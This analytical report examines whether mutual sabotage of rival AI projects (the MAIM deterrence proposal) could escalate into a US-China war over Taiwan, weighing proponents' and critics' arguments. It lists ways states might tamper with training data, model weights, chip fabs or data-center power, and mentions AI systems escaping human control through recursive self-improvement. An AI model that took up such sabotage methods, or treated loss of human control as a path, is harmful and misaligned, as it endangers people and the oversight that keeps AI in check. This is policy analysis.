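# Would Sabotage-Based Deterrence of Rival AI Projects Spill into a War over Taiwan?

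## The Taiwan dispute, AI infrastructure and the terms of the debate

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which rival states refrain from seeking AI dominance because each expects the others to sabotage any project that attempts it. Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) coined the term in March 2025. They meant it both as a description of the existing relationship between the United States and China and as a policy for the two countries to build on.

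China and the United States, which are rivals in AI, could also fight over Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people. China claims the island, the United States arms it, and its factories make most of the advanced chips on which AI depends. AI sabotage could therefore happen during a military crisis. The term covers any deliberate act by one state to slow or disable another's AI development, from covert tampering to missile strikes. Sabotage might cause, hasten or widen a cross-strait war (armed conflict between China and Taiwan, with or without the United States). This report calls any of these outcomes spillover.

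In a hypothetical case, Chinese warships gather east of Taiwan and army units move toward ports on the Chinese coast, in what Beijing calls a routine exercise. In the same week, a large AI training run in the United States collapses after months on tens of thousands of chips. Engineers restart it from a saved copy and it collapses again. Nobody can trace the failures to a bug or a faulty part, and officials in Washington start to suspect foreign sabotage. If China did it, it might only have wanted to stop a rival that was about to pull ahead in AI, much as MAIM predicts. The sabotage might also be the start of a campaign against Taiwan, with the AI company as one of many targets. Or China might have had nothing to do with it. Washington would want to respond differently in each case, and it might have only days to choose. Beijing would face the same difficulty if a Chinese run failed while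 American carriers were heading toward the strait.

### What Beijing, Taipei and Washington hold

The dispute goes back to 1949, when the Communists won the Chinese civil war and the Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island but counts it as Chinese territory. Xi Jinping, China's leader, called unification an "unwavering historical mission" in a speech on November 12, 2026, and said Beijing wanted it to happen peacefully. He did not mention force, but China has never renounced its use, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026).

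Taiwan's government rejects the claim. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) regards Taiwan as already sovereign, so it sees no need to declare independence. The opposition Kuomintang, heir to the Nationalists of 1949, favors closer contact with the mainland. In local elections on November 28, 2026, the DPP won ten of the 22 top-level mayor and county magistrate posts, up from five. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, judges that the result makes a DPP victory in the 2028 national elections more likely. Beijing treats the party as separatist and will not welcome that prospect.

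Washington's position is harder to state, partly by design. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. For decades it has said that it "does not support" Taiwan's independence, and Xi has pressed President Donald Trump to say instead that it "opposes" independence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, 2026). That change would move Washington from declining to back independence to working against it.

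The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires the United States to provide Taiwan with the means to defend itself, but it does not oblige American forces to fight. It declares any attempt to decide the island's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, a matter of grave concern, and leaves the president and Congress to determine the response. Washington officially leaves open whether American forces would fight, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) reports that in polls over the past five years, about half of the Taiwanese public expected the United States to send soldiers against an invasion and about half did not. So in the hypothetical case above, an American president would be judging a suspected attack on an AI company before saying, and perhaps before deciding, whether the United States would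 join the war.

Much would depend on whether China invaded Taiwan or blockaded it. To invade, China would have to land troops across a strait about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. That would take many landing ships and field hospitals and a great deal of fuel, and analysts would probably notice the buildup in satellite pictures. In a blockade, Chinese ships, aircraft and missiles would stop traffic in and out until Taipei gave way. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so the pressure would build over weeks, and Beijing could tighten or relax it at will. A blockade could even begin with coast guard inspections, which Beijing could present as law enforcement. Washington would have to decide quickly how to respond to an invasion, but it would have room to wait in a blockade. Whoever tried to break through the blockade would have to fire first.

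### Where things stand in late 2026

China held its last named exercise around Taiwan, Justice Mission 2025, in late December 2025. In early November 2026 it held a larger one without announcing it. The fullest account is AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), a Reuters report that relies largely on an unnamed senior Taiwanese security official. It reports that more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels from three of China's regional commands massed at one point and practiced attacks on other militaries and on cities, including Taiwan's. A submarine also fired an intercontinental ballistic missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland. The official took the scale as a sign that China was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations across the western Pacific. Taipei has an interest in presenting the drills this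 way, and Beijing describes an aircraft carrier's role in them as routine.

Independent counts support the story only in part. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) compiles the daily figures that Taiwan's defense ministry publishes. Chinese naval vessels near the island averaged 7.67 a day in November, the most in any month of 2026, and the 49 aircraft counted on November 2 were the most on any day that year. Yet the month's 294 sorties were 27% below the 402 in November 2025. The tempo also seemed to follow the political calendar. The ministry counted an average of four aircraft a day during the week that spanned a summit in Shenzhen, and none on the day Taiwan voted. China's coast guard also conducted two law-enforcement patrols in the exclusive economic zone east of Taiwan, and a blockade by inspection might start with this sort of activity.

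This is relevant to the failed training run because the first days of a real mobilization could look much like the November exercise if China can gather 100 ships without announcing it and then send many of them home.

Diplomacy has meanwhile gone fairly smoothly. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, where Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. The two also agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the talks were named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to AI), and a direct communication channel for AI incidents was added. Some have compared the channel to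 the Cold War's red telephone, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. A wrecked training run may not qualify, and a government that had sabotaged one would be unlikely to admit it.

The September visit changed little on Taiwan. David Sacks wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* that Trump did not adopt the word "opposes" and that his officials said policy had not changed. Taipei has more reason to worry about American arms sales. An $11 billion package that Washington approved in December 2025 is going ahead, but Trump has held back another worth about $14 billion and called it a "very good negotiating chip".

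The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Shortly before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would use a dialogue there to share methods of testing AI and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), mentions neither. According to Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump repeated that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump has said that he and Xi will meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami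 in December.

### How frontier AI is made, and where

Frontier AI systems are the most capable currently available, and making one takes a lot of compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply. A design firm draws up the chip. A fab, or semiconductor factory, prints the design onto silicon with machines, the most advanced of which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Packaging plants then join the processor and fast memory into a single unit, and other plants mount the units in servers. Tens of thousands of these go into a data center, where they need cooling, fast connections to one another and as much electricity as a city might use.

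A training run can't begin until then. The chips work together on a single calculation for weeks or months, feeding the model enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce its errors. Hardware breaks often at this scale, so engineers save copies of the weights as they go and resume from the latest good one. A crash may set them back a few hours, but an unnoticed fault that corrupts the saved copies can set them back much further.

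| Link | Taiwan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A smaller role | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Huawei and others |
| Fabs | The most advanced plants of TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker | Newer TSMC plants in Arizona; Intel | SMIC and others, some way behind |
| Packaging and servers | Many of the main suppliers | Growing, from a small base | Suppliers for domestic chips |
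| Data centers | Few | The most of any country | The second most |
| Electricity | Mostly from imported fuel | Slow grid connections hold back new sites | More than twice American output |
| Frontier training runs | None of note | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba |

Other countries also matter, especially the Netherlands for the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korea for memory. But American AI companies depend heavily on Taiwan. Nvidia's newest AI server platform, Vera Rubin, draws on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. According to the article, shortages of labor and water make this doubtful, and the new plants may come too late to matter for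 the decisive stage of the AI race.

China depends less than the United States on chips made in Taiwan, and its dependence may be shrinking. American export controls already keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and regulators in Beijing are weighing a proposal to stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. The article concludes from this that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its fabs. That seems right about motive, since China's claim to the island is decades older than the AI boom. But because China is less dependent, a war that stopped production in Taiwan would probably do more harm to American AI than to Chinese AI.

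The United States leads China in AI by months rather than years, according to most estimates, though the exact gap is uncertain. It appeared to narrow in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. With a lead that short, sabotage that delayed a project by half a year, without destroying it, might be enough to change which country is ahead.

It is less certain that both countries are running the same race. Many American companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. If so, MAIM may overstate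 how much Beijing would risk to stop an American project, at least for now. The same study warns that a race to AGI could raise the risk of military conflict. It also urges Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, so the idea of sabotaging a rival's AI is no longer confined to those who proposed MAIM.

### The vocabulary of deterrence and escalation

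Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing it that the act would fail or bring more harm than benefit. The United States sells Taiwan anti-ship missiles, for example, so that Chinese planners will expect to lose too many ships in a landing. Deterrence works only if the opponent notices the threat and believes it.

Strategists use an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts ordered from mild to severe, to reason about how a conflict grows. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published one with 44 rungs in 1965. A short one for Taiwan might climb from coast guard inspections to a blockade, then to missile strikes on ports, and finally to nuclear weapons. AI sabotage is hard to place on such a ladder. Ruining a training run need not hurt anyone, which suggests a low rung, but a government that believes its future power depends on that run may put the sabotage near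 the top.

Disagreement of this kind can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's deliberate act crosses a threshold that it did not know mattered to the other. Suppose American hackers deliberately cut the power to a Chinese data center during a crisis, and the same substation turns out to supply an air-defense headquarters. They would have blinded China's air defenses without meaning to.

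A state attacks preemptively when it believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in the Sinai, although historians still argue over how imminent the danger was. In a preventive war, a state fights now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. AI sabotage would ordinarily be preventive, because the attacker fears what a rival could do with a finished system. During a mobilization, the two kinds of attack would be harder to tell apart. If the targeted data center also runs military planning software, its owner could easily mistake a preventive attack on an AI project for a preemptive attack on its armed forces.

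### Three positions

People who have thought about the danger hold roughly three views, and they would handle the failed training run differently. Some think sabotage can stay limited. They would point out that nobody died and nobody has claimed the act, so Washington could protest in private or reply in kind and keep the matter separate from Taiwan. Others think sabotage would escalate, because officials who see warships gathering will not treat the failure as a separate matter about AI, and may strike back at the forces they think are coming. A third group thinks a war over Taiwan would itself lead to sabotage, because both sides would have military reasons to hit fabs, power supplies and data centers, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

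## The case that sabotage threats can be kept limited

The idea that AI sabotage can stay limited comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced MAIM. They expect governments to be tempted to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They write that they do not advocate attacks. They want governments to prepare for the temptation, so that deterrence relies mainly on threats and any attack damages little beyond an AI project.

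### Why a rival would want to stop the project

The argument starts with a state that is about to build superintelligence. That state could use the system against its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger every country, including itself. A promise of good behavior does little to reassure rivals, because it doesn't cover a loss of control.

Much of the fear concerns nuclear weapons. China and the United States each rely on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that research could take this ability away, for example by producing an effective missile defense or a way to locate hidden submarines.

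The decisive stage could also go quickly once it began. In this stage, called an intelligence recursion, AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000, all world-class and working at 100 times human speed. A rival that started a few months behind might never catch up, so it would want to act early.

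Hendrycks and colleagues think stopping a rival AI project would be fairly easy. Hendrycks said in an interview that one undisclosed flaw in an office chat program would expose nearly everything happening inside the leading American AI companies. A large data center is visible from space and cannot withstand a missile. Its owner could bury it, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect that construction would then take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

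A government has less reason to start an AI project if it expects a rival to sabotage it just before completion. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed in TIME, describes how either side might make this threat. If Beijing came close to recursive AI self-improvement before the American labs did, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. If the American labs came close first, Xi or Vladimir Putin might threaten American data centers. This deterrence doesn't require a treaty, as long as each side understands that the other could wreck its project and probably would.

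However, every step has to hold. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, Delaney thinks China would be about 60% likely to respond with sabotage that delayed the United States by at least six months, and if that happened, Washington would be about 60% likely to back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25% chance that all three steps hold. These figures are one analyst's judgment. Delaney finds the strategic logic strong but still expects the chain to fail more often than not.

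### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder with four named thresholds. Spying comes below all of them.

| Threshold crossed | What a state might do | What the project's owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spy on the project and its staff | Usually nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to tamper with training data, model weights or chip fabs | A disappointing model, or failures that look like bugs |
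| Overt sabotage | Launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants | An outage that is plainly an attack |
| Kinetic | Attack data centers physically | Wreckage, and possibly deaths |
| Broader hostilities | Threaten or attack things unrelated to AI | A wider conflict |

The last threshold changes the purpose of the threat. *Refining MAIM*, a critical essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as its author's own view, explains the change with the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial persuades an opponent that its plan will fail, while punishment persuades it that it will end up worse off even if the plan succeeds. Ruining a training run is denial, and attacking a country's ports over one is punishment. Strategists often consider denial less escalatory, and the case for limited sabotage depends on stopping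 short of punishment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that states could stop well short of war and that kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary. Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in an interview because an attacker can disable the power plant that supplies the data center. Covert sabotage may not require even that. Training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. This helps the attacker avoid blame, and it lets a victim government that would rather not respond say that the system crashed. Because the American lead over China is so short, a delay may be all that the attacker wants.

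*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The Iranian case is closest to the sabotage envisioned under MAIM. The Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges while their operators struggled to find the cause, and no war followed. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and few good ways to retaliate. The German case is weak evidence about restraint because the Allies were already at war with Germany. No known campaign of this kind has targeted a power with the military strength of China or the United States.

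It is also unclear whether the lower rungs would achieve enough. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI, and AI developers can restore a saved copy of a model. The essay gives a first-hand account of tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides continued more slowly. A few exercises are weak evidence, but they suggest that covert sabotage could go on for some time without causing a war, and that it might not prevent superintelligence. A government that found it too weak would have to consider more severe action.

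### Measures to prevent a wider conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep sabotage limited, each of which addresses a different way it could escalate.

The victim of a minor act of sabotage could mistake it for the start of a major attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes that both governments know the escalation ladder in advance, and know that the other side knows it. If Washington had long understood that Beijing would interfere with a training run before it considered anything worse, a ruined run would be less likely to look like the opening of a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there will always be someone who hasn't been told. In a Taiwan crisis, that person could be an admiral who has never had a reason to think about training runs. Hendrycks acknowledged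 in March 2025 that China was not yet thinking in these terms. The two governments have since agreed to talk about AI, but they have not announced a shared ladder.

A second danger is having too few mild options. A president who learned late about a threatening project, and had only missiles to stop it, would have to use them or do nothing. Under the proposal, states would develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that nobody faces that choice.

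Attacks could also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. A power plant that serves a data center may also serve a city, and a blackout there would put the victim's government under far more pressure to respond. The paper recommends building large data centers in remote places, and compares this to siting missiles away from cities during the Cold War. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says the purpose is to keep attacks from growing into broader conflicts. This recommendation is harder to apply to existing data centers, such as the one xAI built in the city of Memphis, which is among the largest American AI clusters.

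A state might also attack a harmless project by mistake. Spies may report that a data center is running an intelligence recursion when it is only answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states separate destabilizing projects from acceptable uses and let rivals check, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. It suggests that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether the project complied with agreed limits, so that inspectors would not carry away trade secrets, but it acknowledges that this is speculative. If such inspections worked, a state could leave ordinary AI services alone, and the victim of an attack on one project would be less likely to see it as an attack on its whole economy.

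The final measure is to leave the projects vulnerable. If China saw the United States moving its main AI project into a mountain, it would have a reason to strike hard before the work was finished. The paper compares this measure with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defenses so that neither would fear losing its ability to retaliate. It proposes similar understandings that neither side will fortify its data centers.

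Most of these measures would take years to put in place, and a crisis over Taiwan could begin in weeks. The two governments would probably have to handle it with only the measures they had already arranged.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return, but the two are less alike than their names suggest. MAD threatens punishment that comes after an attack and cannot undo it, whereas sabotage under MAIM comes before the project is complete and succeeds if the superintelligence is never built. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear program. The op-ed in TIME blurred this distinction by warning that destabilizing projects must "provoke retaliation", although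 the paper's argument requires prevention.

MAIM could survive a good deal of actual sabotage. Nuclear deterrence has failed if anyone fires, whereas two countries could damage each other's training runs every few months and still prevent each other from building superintelligence. The threat of sabotage is also easier to believe. During the Cold War, many Europeans doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris, but few people would doubt that China might hack an American AI company. However, sabotage that carries little risk for the attacker may also do little damage, and a determined government might accept the losses and try again.

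MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state may hold back simply because it expects someone to disable its project. This is an advantage in peacetime, but not knowing the saboteur would be a serious problem in the failed training run described earlier, because American officials would be trying to work out whether China was about to attack Taiwan. China would be the obvious suspect, but Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage American AI, since it has little hope of competing. American officials could easily blame Beijing for a Russian operation during a Chinese mobilization.

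MAD would remain in force alongside MAIM, so both governments would know that responding to a ruined training run could, through further escalation, lead to nuclear war. This gives supporters of limited sabotage some reason to expect restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the arrangement to be temporary, and hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to a system with better verification.

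### Where the ladder reaches Taiwan

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Taiwan mainly as a weak point in the supply of chips. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an invasion or blockade would end the American advantage in compute, and that many forecasters put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20% or more. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making more chips elsewhere. They do not consider what would happen to sabotage threats during a Taiwan crisis, but two entries on their ladder are directly relevant.

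One form of covert sabotage is tampering with chip fabs. The fabs that matter most to an American AI project belong to TSMC and are in Taiwan. If Beijing tampered with them, one of the mildest steps on the escalation ladder between China and the United States would take place on an island that China claims, at the company on which the island's economy most depends. Taipei would have to decide whether this was an industrial accident or the first attack in a campaign, perhaps with a hundred Chinese ships nearby. If Washington chose the same option against a Chinese project, the factories would probably be on the Chinese mainland.

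The deterrence proposal places fab tampering low on its escalation ladder because the tampering is secret, but it would no longer be minor once anyone discovered it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists destroying chip supply chains among the extreme forms of sabotage, alongside destroying data centers. Spoiling a batch of chips is much less serious than destroying a plant, but managers might not know which had happened on the day production stopped. The proposal's safeguards would not help much, because TSMC's main plants are near large cities and also make chips for phones and many other products.

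Fab tampering would also be a poor way to stop a project that was nearly finished. Chips take months to get from a fab to a working data center, so the damage would affect only later training runs. If a Taiwanese fab failed during a mobilization, American officials would therefore have good reason to suspect that the aim was to weaken Taiwan, even if Beijing's real concern was AI.

The other point at which Taiwan could become involved is the top of the ladder, where states threaten things unrelated to AI. The paper describes this partly as climbing escalation ladders that already exist, and China and the United States have one over Taiwan. Ordinarily, a Chinese threat to blockade the island because of an American data center would sound far-fetched. If the ships were already in position, Beijing could make the threat with little extra effort, and Washington would have to take it seriously.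 The United States could also use forces already sent to protect Taiwan to pressure a Chinese AI project.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state could threaten non-AI assets long before a rival's project goes online, for instance during construction. The most dangerous type of threat could therefore come first, rather than after milder measures have failed. The two governments might then bargain over a data center and Taiwan at the same time, each worried that giving way on one would look like weakness on the other.

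### Limited sabotage during a Taiwan crisis

A supporter of limited sabotage could rule out both entries on the ladder during a crisis and still have most of the ladder left. If Beijing feared a particular American training run while a hundred of its ships were exercising near Taiwan, it could interfere with that run and leave alone the fabs, the power grid and anything the American military used. It would be demanding that Washington suspend one project, which is a much smaller demand than giving up Taiwan. Nobody would have died, and a president who had not gone to war over the exercises would be unlikely to do so over a crashed computer system. American officials could also publicly blame a technical fault while they decided what to do.

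Starting small would also leave time to talk. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show Washington where Beijing's limits were before either side did anything irreversible. But an attack that looks like a bug can't serve as a warning. If Beijing stayed silent, Washington might miss the warning or assume that the sabotage was part of a plan against Taiwan. If Beijing announced what it had done, the president would find it much harder not to respond. Beijing's best course would probably be to admit the sabotage privately and state clearly that it concerned only AI. This would work only if Beijing were willing to make that admission and Washington believed it.

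Beijing might also be able to wait until a naval exercise ended before acting against the American project, if it wanted to keep its fears about AI separate from its claim to Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas a naval exercise usually ends within days or weeks. Beijing would lose that option if the American project was nearly complete, or if the exercise turned into a long blockade. It would also have less reason for restraint if fighting had already begun. Delaney remarks that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would then seem less outlandish.

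## The case that sabotage would escalate, and the replies

MAIM's critics doubt that sabotage would stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, even in peacetime. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, published a commentary against the proposal in March 2025, the same month the proposal appeared. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, built on that commentary. MIRI's essay came out in April. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all of them in September.

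Very little of this debate concerns Taiwan. Wildeford and Delaney do not mention the island, and neither do Hendrycks and Khoja. MIRI uses American efforts to deter an invasion of Taiwan only to illustrate how deterrence works. The exception is a footnote in a later collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon considers whether AGI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island. Applying the other arguments to a Taiwan crisis extends them beyond what their authors discussed.

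### The missing safety of waiting

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence works because of seven features. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this in advance. They argue that MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven: rivals may not see an AI project's progress, no obvious line separates an acceptable project from a dangerous one, attacks are hard to trace, and governments do not yet operate by MAIM's rules. They consider the other three doubtful.

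Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could safely strike first, so a government could wait out a crisis without losing its deterrent. Under MAIM, each side permanently threatens to strike first. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably block any later attack, so a rival that waited might lose its only chance to strike.

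Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the nuclear parallel only as a teaching aid, and that nuclear deterrence has survived even when some of its assumptions were strained. This is a fair answer to Wildeford and Delaney's list, because a plan to obstruct a project need not meet every condition for punishing a nuclear attack. But it does not address Mazarr's point about the risk of waiting, which does not depend on how closely MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence. That risk would matter a great deal in a Taiwan crisis. Governments usually get through a naval standoff by letting time pass, but Chinese leaders who thought an American lab was weeks from a breakthrough would feel they had no time to spare.

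### Sabotage that delays too little

MIRI sets out seven conditions for a deterrent. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted step without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it. The deterring state also needs the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened cost must exceed what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must care about costs and benefits.

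The requirement that the threatened harm be large enough to deter is the one that leads to escalation. A government that believes superintelligence would bring lasting security, or world dominance, has little reason to give up over a delay, which is all that MIRI expects sabotage to achieve. Malware might not disable all of a rival's hardware, because different companies run different kinds and operators could cut the power before it had spread to every machine. To make the threat large enough, the attacker would have to threaten things outside the AI project, which would change the strategy from denial to punishment.

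Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. A state loses its AI program whether it halts the program out of fear or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on. Only the threat of some further harm would change that choice.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that the milder options could disappear. Large AI projects will probably become more secure, and they may be able to use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles. One side might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

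Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Each act of sabotage would show that other states were growing more alarmed. If those states tied their threats to an intelligence recursion, the rival might choose a less dangerous way to make progress. It would also have to spend money and effort on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortified its data centers anyway and refused to negotiate, other states would have good evidence of hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

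This is a plausible account of how pressure might build in peacetime, but it concedes a good deal to the critics, who predict that an attacker will move to harsher measures when mild ones fail. Hendrycks and Khoja also do not say what the sober next steps are. The account is less convincing during a Taiwan crisis. Any government that expected a war would guard its data centers, cut their outside connections and stop answering questions about them, so Beijing could no longer treat those measures as evidence of an American bid for superintelligence.

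In the proponents' favor, a government in a naval standoff might only want to delay a rival's AI project by a month or two, so that it did not have to handle both problems at once. Covert sabotage could probably achieve that, and the attacker would then have no immediate reason to escalate.

### Retaliation outside AI

If China ruined an American training run and the United States ruined a Chinese one in return, China might be content with the exchange, because it is behind and would have lost the less valuable project. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares this to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen, and concludes that a government hoping to deter such attacks would probably have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI sector.

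Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mueller considers a nuclear response to small attacks unlikely. A limited or ambiguous attack below some threshold would carry little or no risk of one, but neither the attacker nor the victim may know in advance where the threshold lies.

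During a Taiwan crisis, Washington could retaliate for an attack on an AI company in many ways short of nuclear war, many of which would involve Taiwan. It could release the arms package that Trump has held back, send more submarines, or start escorting merchant ships into Taiwanese ports. An American president might regard any of these as a measured response, but Beijing would see the United States deepening its commitment to Taiwan.

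Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. This answers the objection that a threat to punish AI development would be unreliable, but the concern here is that the victim of sabotage would retaliate, which it could do whether or not the saboteur's strategy depends on retaliation. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, that sabotaging it is self-defense, and that international norms will come to reflect this. Norms might shift over several years, but during a mobilization Americans would hear that China had attacked an American company while Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan. If both governments did come to regard a bid for superintelligence as an act of war, each could claim that the other had started the conflict.

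However, fear of retaliation could also prevent the sabotage altogether. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In that case, MAIM would fail as a deterrent but would not cause a wider conflict. Mazarr calls the threat of sabotage both not credible and profoundly destabilizing. Those two claims are consistent only if a government might carry out an attack that nobody had expected it to dare.

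Mueller points out that Japan began a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they were about to lose the AI race for good. But Mueller also thinks that China might be happy to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy its results and put them to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American labs rather than disable them.

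### Damage that spreads beyond the AI project

The companies that train frontier models also serve hospitals, banks and armies, whereas a nuclear missile silo has one purpose. Rehman discusses this problem in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Private companies lead American AI development, and Washington has not said which of them, if any, it would treat as off limits to attack. A foreign government might therefore see an AI company as a soft target, while American officials might see hacking its servers or poisoning its data as a serious provocation.

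Military use of AI makes sabotage more dangerous. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that AI would help commanders follow events and make decisions faster. Rehman expects commercial technology to become more entangled with nuclear command systems. If so, an attack meant to spoil a company's next model could make the Pentagon doubt the models it already uses. Rehman also warns that tampering might damage the safeguards that keep an AI system acting as its operators intend, and suggests that nuclear powers may therefore eventually agree to leave some systems alone.

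Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This seems to overstate what MAIM requires. A saboteur could stop an industry's leading project without destroying the whole industry, and few sites can host the largest training runs. Still, the number of targets would grow quickly if the project's owner could move the work elsewhere after each attack.

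Hendrycks and Khoja say little about collateral damage, apart from recommending that states link sabotage to specific national security interests. One of their arguments that sabotage would work adds to this problem. They note that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. Much of that chain runs through Taiwan, and a Chinese operation to stop chips from leaving the island would both look like a blockade and be one for the people living there.

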